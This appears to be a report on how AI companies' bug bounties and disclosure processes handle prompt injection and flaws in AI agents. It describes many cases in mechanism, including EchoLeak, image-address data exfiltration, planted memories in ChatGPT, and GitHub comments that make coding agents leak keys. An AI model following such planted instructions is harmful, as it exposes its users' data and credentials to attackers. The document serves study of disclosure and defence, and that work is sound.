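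Lack of demonstrable impact is the best reason vendors give for closing a report, and conventional security teams use it too. It rules out reports that a chatbot was rude or invented a password, and a researcher can answer it by showing what an attacker gains. But impact depends on what the assistant is connected to, so a vendor that closes a report for this reason should review the report whenever it gives the assistant a new tool.

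Brown and Jaycox explain that when Google's staff cannot reproduce a report, they cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. Even a clear video is sometimes not enough, because closely related models can respond differently to the same text.

Vendors can reasonably ask researchers how often an attack works, but a flaw can be harmful even if the attack rarely succeeds. OpenAI's safety bounty now accepts agent hijacks only if they work at least half the time, which makes triage easy but excludes an attack that works one time in five.

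OpenAI argued in 2023 that flaws in models cannot be patched, and this is still true. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google still pays researchers for reporting data leaks caused by prompt injection, because it can close the routes through which the data escapes.

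Google wrote in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" to introduce a programme that accepts reports of those risks. It explained that it often should not disable a feature that people can abuse, and should protect it against large-scale abuse instead. Because Google could not simply remove these risks, it treated reports of them differently, but it still accepted them. The statement is the best known on this subject and is easy to misread. Piao and colleagues took their title from it and cite it as a reason for putting harmful content out of scope.

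### The rules at four companies

Google began offering rewards for flaws in generative AI in October 2023. It excluded problems it already knew about and harmful uses already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online (Google, 2023). By December 2024 it had received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one report in six led a product team to change something, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. This is some evidence that reports of AI flaws are not mostly noise.

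In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But it accepts attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently alter the victim's AI environment. Attackers often use prompt injection to do these things, so Google appears to exclude injection by itself but accept it when it causes one of these harms.

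Google wants complaints about content to go through the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button captures the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. The button is better than a form that records only the model's name. Kotsovinos and Flynn also put Google's total rewards for AI-related issues at more than $430,000, but that figure may cover more kinds of report than the $50,000 from ten months earlier.

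Microsoft rates AI flaws by their effect. The ratings guide triage and do not list what earns a bounty. As of November 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection Critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to click, the rating fell to Important. If the attacker could only influence what the model wrote, Microsoft treated the flaw as a content issue and assessed it separately under its responsible AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, was out of scope. The company cites Johann Rehberger, who reported the Bing Chat leak in 2023, on prompt injection.

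OpenAI has two public bounty programmes. Its security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it had paid rewards for 409 flaws by March 2026. That month, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty for problems that create a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers third-party text that reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can move them between the two.

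After this change, the report about false memories that OpenAI closed in 2024 might well qualify. OpenAI still treats such attacks mainly as a safety issue, but researchers can be paid for reporting them, and a report sent to the wrong team can be passed to the right one. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

**Anthropic** has changed its rules less clearly. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covered conventional flaws in its websites and apps, and excluded content issues and "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic has since closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent researchers to a paid one. The paid programme's May 2026 terms drop the exclusion of adversarial testing, but limit the bounty to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". Problems with "model content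 and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, are still out of scope. The terms do not mention prompt injection.

Anthropic is more generous about some jailbreaks. In August 2024 it announced a test of payments for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed, harmful information about biological threats. Paying for a general technique instead of each wording answers Google's objection about duplicates fairly well. However, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even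 after the company has fixed it.

The companies also differ on publication, with Google closest to conventional practice. Google requires researchers to give it time to fix a flaw if they want a reward, but says "we buy bugs, not silence" and does not try to control what they publish. Under its main bounty, Anthropic supports the right to publish but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's safety bounty follows the rules of its security bounty with some additions, so researchers presumably still need OpenAI's permission to publish.

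Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to take legal action over research it judges to be in good faith. It does not promise to leave the researcher's account open, and someone who tests a model by attacking it is more likely to lose their account than to face legal action.

### One leak under four sets of rules

Suppose an attacker shares a document with someone whose AI assistant is connected to their email. When the user asks for a summary, hidden text in the document makes the assistant leak a message from the user's bank through an image that loads automatically, as in the attacks Rehberger reported in 2023.

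| Company | Likely treatment | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In scope for the AI reward programme, with up to $15,000 for a flagship product | Google already lists the problem as a known issue |
| Microsoft | Critical or Important | Whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction |
| OpenAI | In scope for the safety bounty, or moved to the security bounty | The attack works less than half the time |
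| Anthropic | Unclear | Whether the researcher can show a flaw in the code as well as in the model's response |

Google is the most certain to take the report seriously, because its examples of qualifying bugs include a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000*. Microsoft would also take it seriously, although its ratings separate attacks that require a click from those that don't, and it doesn't specify which category typing a question falls into.

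A researcher reporting to Anthropic would do best to point out that the app loads images from any server, since that is a flaw in code. The argument would be harder if the assistant had instead used its normal ability to send email, because all the code would then have worked correctly. Anthropic may well accept both reports in practice, but the researcher cannot know that in advance from its terms.

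If the document only makes the assistant display a false warning telling the user to call a number and confirm their password, Microsoft would treat it as a content issue. HiddenLayer showed Google a similar attack in 2024. Google accepts some phishing attacks, but the ones it lists involve web code that an attacker plants persistently on a Google site for other users to see, so HiddenLayer might get much the same answer today.

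### Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

The companies' rules mostly match the position that Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, takes in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. Thacker used to treat prompt injection as a flaw that vendors could fix. He now argues that in about 95% of cases it is only the way an attack is delivered, and that the vulnerability is whatever the product lets the model do next.

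He gives the example of an app that answers questions about a user's email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the app might leak the user's data in three ways:

- It displays an image from the attacker's server, with the data in the address. The developer can allow images only from trusted sites.
- It emails the data to the attacker. The developer can make the user approve every outgoing message.
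- It visits a web page whose address contains the data. The developer can let it open only the addresses that the user has provided.

The same injected email could cause all three leaks, but each needs its own fix. Thacker says that some companies see "prompt injection" in several reports and close all but one as duplicates, which costs researchers money and leaves flaws unfixed. He advises researchers to name the effect in the report's title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

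But companies can have good reasons for grouping reports. In its May 2026 terms, Anthropic warns that it will probably close many reports about getting past Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because it is working on a broader fix for all of them. Security teams should group reports this way if they have one cause. However, researchers have to take the company's word that they do until the fix arrives and they can test their own attacks against it.

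*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post from April 2025, goes further and argues that researchers should publish successful injections and keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design. According to the post, blocking one prompt does little because somebody will find another, often on the same day, and calling the first one "fixed" gives customers a false sense of security. The post compares prompt injections to malware. Nobody privately reports each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and security companies share samples so that everyone can defend against them.

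The argument about customers is good. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its email needs to know what can go wrong, and a real example is more persuasive than a general warning. The comparison with malware is weaker, because defenders can automatically recognise a copy of a known virus, but an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. Sharing the prompt's text therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders.

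The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither treats the wording of a prompt as the thing to fix. Together they suggest that if an injection reveals a route the vendor can close, such as images loading from any server, the researcher should report it privately and give the vendor time to close it. If the injection shows only that a model can still be fooled, the vendor has little to repair and secrecy achieves less. Many demonstrations do both, in which case the researcher can publish the general problem and withhold the working attack until the vendor has closed the route.

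0DIN, a Mozilla bounty program that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, bases its payments for flaws in apps on their effect. It offers $2,500 to $7,500 for flaws that allow someone to change data without permission and $5,000 to $15,000 for flaws that allow someone to run code or commands. But 0DIN also keeps prompt injection as a separate category, with severity from low to high.

There is a case for treating a prompt injection as a vulnerability in itself, because some injections do harm without leaking data or changing an account. Thacker's example is an AI system that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might tell it to ignore a break-in. The only complete safeguard would be for a person to check every log, which would make the system pointless. Like a job applicant who hides text in a CV, the attacker has changed a decision,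 and Thacker accepts that in such cases the injection itself is the vulnerability.

Rules based on impact can miss injections that change a model's decisions. Microsoft classes an injection that only influences a model's output as a content issue, even if that output decides whether to raise an alarm or whom to interview. But it rates tampering with a model's training as Critical if the model then makes decisions that affect other users. Poisoned training often deserves the higher rating because it can affect every user, but when a model fails to raise an alarm about a break-in, the victim suffers the same harm from either attack. OpenAI's safety bounty may handle such cases better, because it considers other harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm".

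## Reports against AI agents, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many AI assistants could also edit code and run commands, so a prompt injection could do more damage. Vendors' responses to reports ranged from a full advisory to no answer, sometimes within the same company.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. The team called the flaw EchoLeak. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee did not have to click on anything.

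Johann Rehberger had reported much the same leak in Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft limited which servers Copilot could load images from, but Aim Labs found a way to pass the data through a permitted Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and Aim Labs published its research. Microsoft said that customers had nothing to install and that it knew of no victims. Five months is slow by the standard of a 90-day deadline, but otherwise Microsoft handled EchoLeak much as it would a flaw in Windows. It published an advisory even though customers didn't need to act, so companies using Copilot could find out that their data had been at risk.

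### Rehberger's month of bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published 29 posts about flaws in AI agents, most of them coding agents. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, and it often has access to passwords and keys. An attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page to try to make the agent send those keys to the attacker or run a malicious program.

Rehberger had reported the flaws to the vendors first. Many fixed them quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). His closing list of posts, Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, does not count the fixes, so only a partial tally of who met a 90-day or 120-day limit is possible:

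| Outcome | Products |
|---|---|
| Rehberger marks the flaws as fixed | Amp (three posts) |
| The flaw has a CVE number | Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot |
| The vendor acknowledged the report, then stopped replying | Devin (more than 120 days), Windsurf (about 12 weeks) |

Rehberger reported flaws in Devin, Cognition's AI agent, on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer his questions about a fix or a publication date, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025). The company behind the coding tool Windsurf also acknowledged his report of 30 May but did not answer his questions, according to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. One of the Windsurf flaws let an attacker plant a memory that kept leaking data, as in Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT, according to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* (2025).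 Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf that July, so seven of the 29 posts concerned products that ended up with one owner. The sale may partly explain why Windsurf did not answer him.

HiddenLayer (2025) emailed Windsurf about a separate flaw on 1 August and asked for an update on 14 August, but it too had received no response when it published on 17 October. Its attack stole a secret from a project file even when the user had turned off automatic execution.

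Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had not fixed within 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. That fits Devin fairly well, since people use it to browse and run commands without supervision. But Devin could also leak data by loading images from an attacker's server, and blocking those images would have barely affected its users.

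Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business AWS, had nearly the same flaw. Claude Code requires the user's approval for most commands, but it had a list of supposedly harmless ones that ran without approval. Some of these look up internet addresses, and an attacker can hide stolen data in the address. The Claude Code flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284. Amazon Q Developer also ran such commands without approval, and Rehberger suggested taking them off the list.

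He struggled to find out where to report this. On 5 July he wrote to an email address on the product's GitHub page, and AWS later asked him to use its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne. The programme did not cover Amazon's AI products, so he waited a few more days while AWS added them, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to his posts about related flaws in Amazon Q Developer and in Kiro, another AWS coding tool. It was published on 7 October, more than a month after the posts.

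A vendor that handles one report well may not do so with the next. Cursor's image leak from the August series has a CVE, but the security company Mindgard published a different Cursor flaw while it was still unpatched. In *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard complains that it got no response and presents publishing as the only way left to protect users.

### Reports to OpenAI

Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, reported two ChatGPT flaws to OpenAI in December 2024. Both got around protections that OpenAI had added.

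One flaw was in the check that OpenAI introduced in 2023 to stop ChatGPT loading images from unsafe addresses. The check always allowed addresses on bing.com, but Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that forward the visitor to other websites. An attacker could set up a page for each letter of the alphabet and make ChatGPT load the pages in the order that spelled out the user's data.

The other flaw concerned ChatGPT's memories. ChatGPT uses a second model to browse the web. Tenable calls this model SearchGPT, and it has no access to the user's memories. Tenable planted instructions in the comments under a blog post that made SearchGPT include further instructions in its answer to ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed them, so a stranger's comment could add or leak memories.

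OpenAI handled the two reports differently. When Tenable asked for a security contact on 10 December, OpenAI invited it to send the report in the same email thread and acknowledged the report that day, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*. When Tenable asked about the memory flaw on 23 December, an automatic reply directed it to the bounty platform Bugcrowd. Tenable explained that it could not use the platform, but on 30 December OpenAI directed it there twice more and wrote that the bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you". An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable had been using the right address, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*.

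OpenAI added another person to both conversations on 3 January 2025. From 12 January, Tenable asked for updates five times about the address check and six times about the memories. Its timelines show no replies to these messages and end in March, after about 12 weeks, with neither flaw fixed.

In November 2025 Tenable published seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including these two. According to its report, *HackedGPT*, Tenable had by then worked directly with OpenAI to fix some of them. But several attacks still worked in ChatGPT 5, including one that leaked private data through the Bing addresses. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so OpenAI had left that route open for at least eight months after first being told of it. Rehberger's first post that August described another hole in the same check, which trusted a Microsoft cloud domain where anybody can rent storage.

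The security company Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it that day and patched it within two weeks, according to a press release from Aurascape. The flaw let users misuse the temporary computer on which the agent runs, but did not expose customer data. OpenAI may have responded quickly because engineers could recognise the flaw as an ordinary software problem without taking a position on prompt injection.

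The next dispute was about OpenAI's log viewer, a web page where companies that build their own assistants on OpenAI's models can read past conversations. PromptArmor, which had reported the Slack AI flaw in 2024, found that the viewer loaded any image that appeared in a model's answer.

Suppose a bank's assistant reads a poisoned web page while checking a customer's identity, and produces an image whose address contains the customer's passport number. The bank's app detects the attack, blocks the answer and flags the conversation for review. When a developer opens the conversation in OpenAI's viewer, the image loads and the attacker gets the passport number, even though the bank's app had blocked the answer.

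PromptArmor reported this flaw through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025, supplied steps to reproduce it on 20 November and answered questions on three more days. Bugcrowd's triagers closed the report as not applicable on 4 December. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, OpenAI had never seen the report. OpenAI's staff read the published article and confirmed the flaw. On 22 January 2026, they reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way.

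The closure is hard to defend on technical grounds, because OpenAI had been dealing with the same mistake in ChatGPT since 2023. PromptArmor was more forgiving and wrote that prompt injection reports are hard to triage because they often don't fit existing vulnerability categories.

### Three coding agents on GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Outsiders can propose a change to a public project (a pull request) or describe a problem (an issue). Many projects have an AI agent that reads these messages automatically and holds keys to the project and to the AI service.

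In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three of these agents. He had developed the attack with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Instructions in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment could make the agent reveal its keys on GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, including the vendors' replies.

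**Anthropic** received the report in October 2025. The affected tool, Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for security problems. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub keys, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 ("Critical") and paid $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. It blocked the command Guan had used to read the keys and added a security section to the documentation. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

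A $100 reward is strange for a critical flaw, but it is the amount Anthropic's May 2026 terms offer for a report that leads the company to document a risk. Anthropic may have seen the new documentation as the report's main result, even though the severity score indicated a serious vulnerability.

**Google** paid $1,337 for the flaw in Gemini CLI Action, which responds to GitHub issues. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions but left the agent with the same tools (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

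**GitHub** received the report about its Copilot Agent in February 2026, according to the blog VibeCodeHQ. It closed the report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that it could not reproduce the problem. Guan then extracted code from the product showing that GitHub had built a filter to keep such keys away from the agent's commands. This was strong evidence that GitHub did not consider the behaviour harmless. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March. It described the problem as an "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict the access further.

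Microsoft Threat Intelligence reported the same kind of exposure in a competitor's product, saying that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could leak a project's secrets when an agent processed untrusted content.

None of the three vendors fixed the underlying problem, which is that an agent that reads strangers' messages also has powerful tools and valuable keys. Guan pointed out that another standard command would get around Anthropic's block, although he did not attempt a full bypass. He recommended giving each agent only the tools and keys it needs. An agent that reviews code, for example, may not need to run commands.

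### What users lose without an advisory

None of the three vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory for these flaws. Guan was concerned that people using old versions "may never know they are vulnerable".

Projects often keep using one version of a tool so that an update can't break their work. They don't change it until someone gives them a reason to. Security scanners compare installed software with lists of CVEs, so they will not flag a flaw that has no CVE. A note in the documentation mostly reaches people who are installing the tool for the first time.

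Updating the agent also does not disable a key that an attacker has already copied, so the owner has to cancel that key and issue another. In Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, the keys could appear in the log of an automated run, which people rarely read. An advisory could have told projects to search old logs, look for hidden text in issues they had given to Copilot, and replace any keys that might have leaked.

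Even after OpenAI fixes its log viewer, the bank in the earlier example would want to know which conversations its developers had opened before the fix.

### Cases from the summer of 2026

In June 2026, Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems, reported a flaw in xAI's chatbot Grok. If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the page could make Grok send the user's chat history to an attacker. The page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. The encryption hid the instructions from filters that scan text, but Grok could decrypt them by running a short program, and then treated the result as trustworthy.

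The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published it the next day without the working text, according to its *Grok chat history leak* (2026). SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), summarising an Ars Technica report, also describes the flaw as unfixed. Adversa AI had given xAI less than the 90 days that Google Project Zero allows, but users could protect themselves by not giving Grok unfamiliar pages, and withholding the text made the attack harder to copy. Adversa AI also used encrypted instructions to get Gemini to produce content it normally refuses, though the success rate fell sharply over the summer.

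Microsoft took longer to fix a reported problem than xAI had been given, but it disclosed the problem publicly. Researchers told Microsoft in December 2025 about flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that exposed information from a victim's session. Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026 and listed the problem in its Security Update Guide as CVE-2026-24301, according to The Hacker News. The fix took about eight months, even longer than the one for EchoLeak.

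Reports about coding agents were also getting more formal treatment by August 2026. At the Black Hat conference that month, the security company Novee showed how a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The vendors' responses went further than most of those Guan received, as Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports:

- **Anthropic** released several patches for Claude Code and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.
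- **Google** gave the flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity of 10.0. It changed which projects the tool trusts when nobody is supervising it, even though the change could break customers' existing setups.
- **OpenAI** separated the stages of its own automated work so that one could not pass an attacker's instructions to the next. It also documented that AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for its Codex agent, may contain untrusted text. Novee warned that customers with similar setups could still be vulnerable.

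Google's change is the clearest improvement, because this time it restricted the product. After Guan's report, it had only added warnings for the model to follow. Anthropic's CVE is narrower than the attack that Novee demonstrated. Claude Code could open any page on huggingface.co, a site where anyone can upload files, without asking. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes this as a way to send data out and lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. The CVEs for Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot from Rehberger's series also concern specific mistakes in the product, such as a trusted command or a settings file that the agent could edit.

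In September, companies responded equally unevenly to a flaw that had little to do with language models. Coding agents can install plugins, and marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version of its code. Researchers at Air Security found that four agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it, so a plugin's owner could substitute malicious code. Anthropic and OpenAI released a fix, but Microsoft had not done so for GitHub Copilot by 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. The difficulty of fixing prompt injection cannot explain Microsoft's delay or Google's refusal, because this flaw takes only one line to repair.

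### The cases compared

A dash marks a missing or unconfirmed detail.

| Case | Reported | First reply | Fix | CVE | Vendor's advisory | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT address check | 10 December 2024 | Same day | None by March 2025 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT memories through search | 23 December 2024 | Same day, automatic | None by March 2025 | – | – | – |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | – | By June 2025 | Yes | Yes | – |
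| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Within days | None after 120 days | – | – | – |
| Windsurf (Rehberger) | 30 May 2025 | Within days | None after 12 weeks | – | – | – |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | – | – | – | October 2025, on related flaws | No public bounty |
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | – | Partial | No | No | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | About October 2025 | – | Partial, by November 2025 | No | No | $1,337 |
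| OpenAI log viewer | 17 November 2025 | Within a week | Under way in January 2026 | – | – | – |
| Copilot (consumer version) | December 2025 | – | 18 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | – |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | February 2026 | Closed at first | Under consideration | No | No | $500 |
| Grok | June 2026 | – | None by 19 August 2026 | – | – | – |

Vendors that replied quickly at first did not always keep responding. OpenAI acknowledged the report about its address check on the day it arrived, and Cognition and Windsurf acknowledged theirs within a few days, but all three then left the researchers without answers. CISA and its partners ask vendors to acknowledge a report quickly and to send updates, but these three sent only the acknowledgement.

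Payment was also a poor guide to whether a vendor would disclose a flaw. None of the three vendors that paid Guan publicly disclosed the flaws. Microsoft published CVEs for both of the Copilot flaws in the table that it handled itself, but its subsidiary GitHub published nothing about the Copilot Agent flaw.

These cases are evidence of what can go wrong and of how differently vendors treat similar flaws, but they cannot show how often vendors handle reports badly, because published cases over-represent disputes. A researcher whose report leads to a quick fix has less reason to write about it, and journalists have less reason to cover it. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell AI security products and benefit from attention. HackerOne's count of valid reports about AI rose by 210% in a year, and its count of prompt injection findings rose by 540%, according to Witts (2025),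 in *HackerOne*, but most of those reports never became news stories.

### The vendors' side

Vendors often reply that an attack depends on how the customer has set up the product. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes, for example, that GitHub by default does not give secrets to pull requests from an outsider's copy of a project. This greatly reduces the number of projects exposed to Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, though the projects that had changed the setting were the ones that most needed an advisory. The attacks on the Google and GitHub agents came through issues, which the default does not cover.

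Novee's research weakens the argument further, because Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own GitHub projects, which ran the default configuration. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not set up their agents safely for their own code, they can hardly expect customers to do so without instructions.

AWS made a similar point about Rehberger's posts. It said in its bulletin that the attacks needed an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. This is a fair reason to lower the severity, since the attacker depends on the user to act. However, developers use coding agents to read files, and someone who opens a file on purpose may not know what is hidden in it.

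Anthropic has also relied on warnings. Rehberger showed that when Claude was controlling a computer, a web page could get it to download and run a malicious program. Anthropic closed his report as informative because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk, according to his slides in Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). A warning is a reasonable response to an experimental feature that people can choose to avoid, but it becomes less adequate as the feature becomes part of their daily work.

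Vendors have a stronger case on the volume of reports. Language models can write a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, and a triager may need hours to discover that the flaw doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year were AI-generated rubbish, and that only about 5% of all the reports described real vulnerabilities. Curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company limits its own reports to "what maintainers can actually absorb".

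Reports about AI products are even harder to check, because the chatbot may have invented the evidence and the researcher may sincerely believe it. A bounty platform that filters out reports based on invented evidence saves the vendor a lot of work.

The workload does not fully explain the log-viewer case, though. Bugcrowd's triagers had 17 days, steps to reproduce the flaw and answers to their questions, but they still seem to have put the report in the wrong category. OpenAI had no check that would catch the mistake. It could have reviewed a sample of closed reports, or let researchers appeal to its own security staff.

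A vendor may close a report even when it agrees that the flaw exists. The blog mbgsec describes an attack on Salesforce's assistant Einstein that could redirect a company's emails to its customers through an attacker's server. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on a fix. The researchers listed the ticket as closed and noted that more than 90 days had passed. That leaves the researchers with no open report to follow, and customers with no notice that they should switch the feature off until it is fixed.

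## Launch documents begin to name prompt injection, 2023 to 2025

Customers who never hear about a particular flaw may still learn about that type of attack from a company's launch documents. In early 2023, OpenAI's launch documents dealt mainly with what users might do with a model. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning that strangers could make an agent act against its user, and Anthropic was publishing how often such attacks worked in its tests.

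### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model in March 2023. OpenAI had consulted more than 50 outside experts, and the card covers subjects including hate speech, weapons and the economy. On security, it mostly treats the user as the attacker. Testers checked whether GPT-4 could help someone find software flaws or write phishing emails, and the card includes examples of jailbreaks.

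The gap is clearest where OpenAI discusses GPT-4 with tools. A tester connected the model to web search, scientific papers and a chemical catalogue, and used it to find purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI was concerned that a user could do the same with a dangerous compound. The main text does not mention prompt injection or the possibility that a web page or paper might contain instructions from someone other than the user.

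The attack was already public. On 1 March, about two weeks before GPT-4 came out, Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration in which text planted on a website made Bing Chat try to extract personal information from the user. In the card, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing team for its help with safe deployment, so it was working with people who had good reason to know about the attack. A likely reason for the omission is that the card covered a model, and prompt injection becomes dangerous mainly when a product lets a model read text written by strangers.

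Nine days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, lists "sophisticated prompt injection" among the problems that testers had found, but doesn't explain the term. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to requests that load a page, and acknowledged that this reduced the risk without eliminating it. Two months later, according to Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Johann Rehberger showed ChatGPT reading a malicious page through one plugin, fetching the user's latest email through another, and sending the email away in a web address.

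OpenAI later edited the GPT-4 system card to thank Shane Jones, a software engineer who had publicly pointed out that requests in Morse code could produce images GPT-4 refused to make when asked in English. Security advisories normally credit the finder, and the edit shows that a company can update a system card after launch when someone finds a new problem.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read connected sources such as Google Drive. The prompt injection section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists three possible results: the agent leaks data from a connected account or a site where the user is logged in, does something the user did not intend, or gives a wrong answer. The last is notable because vendors have often treated an attack that changes only a model's output as a content problem. OpenAI warned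 that the impact of an attack could be greater than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once.

The card gives the share of test cases in which the model resisted an attack. OpenAI tested Operator, its earlier browsing agent, with two models, GPT-4o and o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to steal data, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | – | – |
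| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from human testers | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Stealing data the agent must first go and fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent did worst on the tests that most resembled data theft. When the attack required it to fetch private data first, it failed in a third of cases, compared with a quarter for Operator with o3. OpenAI published this decline but did not comment on it. The card omits the number of test cases, so the two-point gap on the other data test could easily be due to chance.

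OpenAI stressed that these tests covered only the model, without the product's other defences. Automated monitors looked for injections, and OpenAI could update them quickly when it learned of a new attack. The agent asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also restricted what the agent could download through its command line.

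In tests, the agent asked for confirmation before acting in 91% of relevant cases, and in 99.9% to 100% of the most serious ones, such as payments. But OpenAI reported these results in the category of the agent's own mistakes. The card does not show how often the agent asked for confirmation when an attacker had told it not to.

OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal data from it. A year earlier, the company had closed Rehberger's report of false memories as a safety issue. His report described a different attack, planting memories, but OpenAI was now willing to remove a feature because attackers might exploit it through untrusted text.

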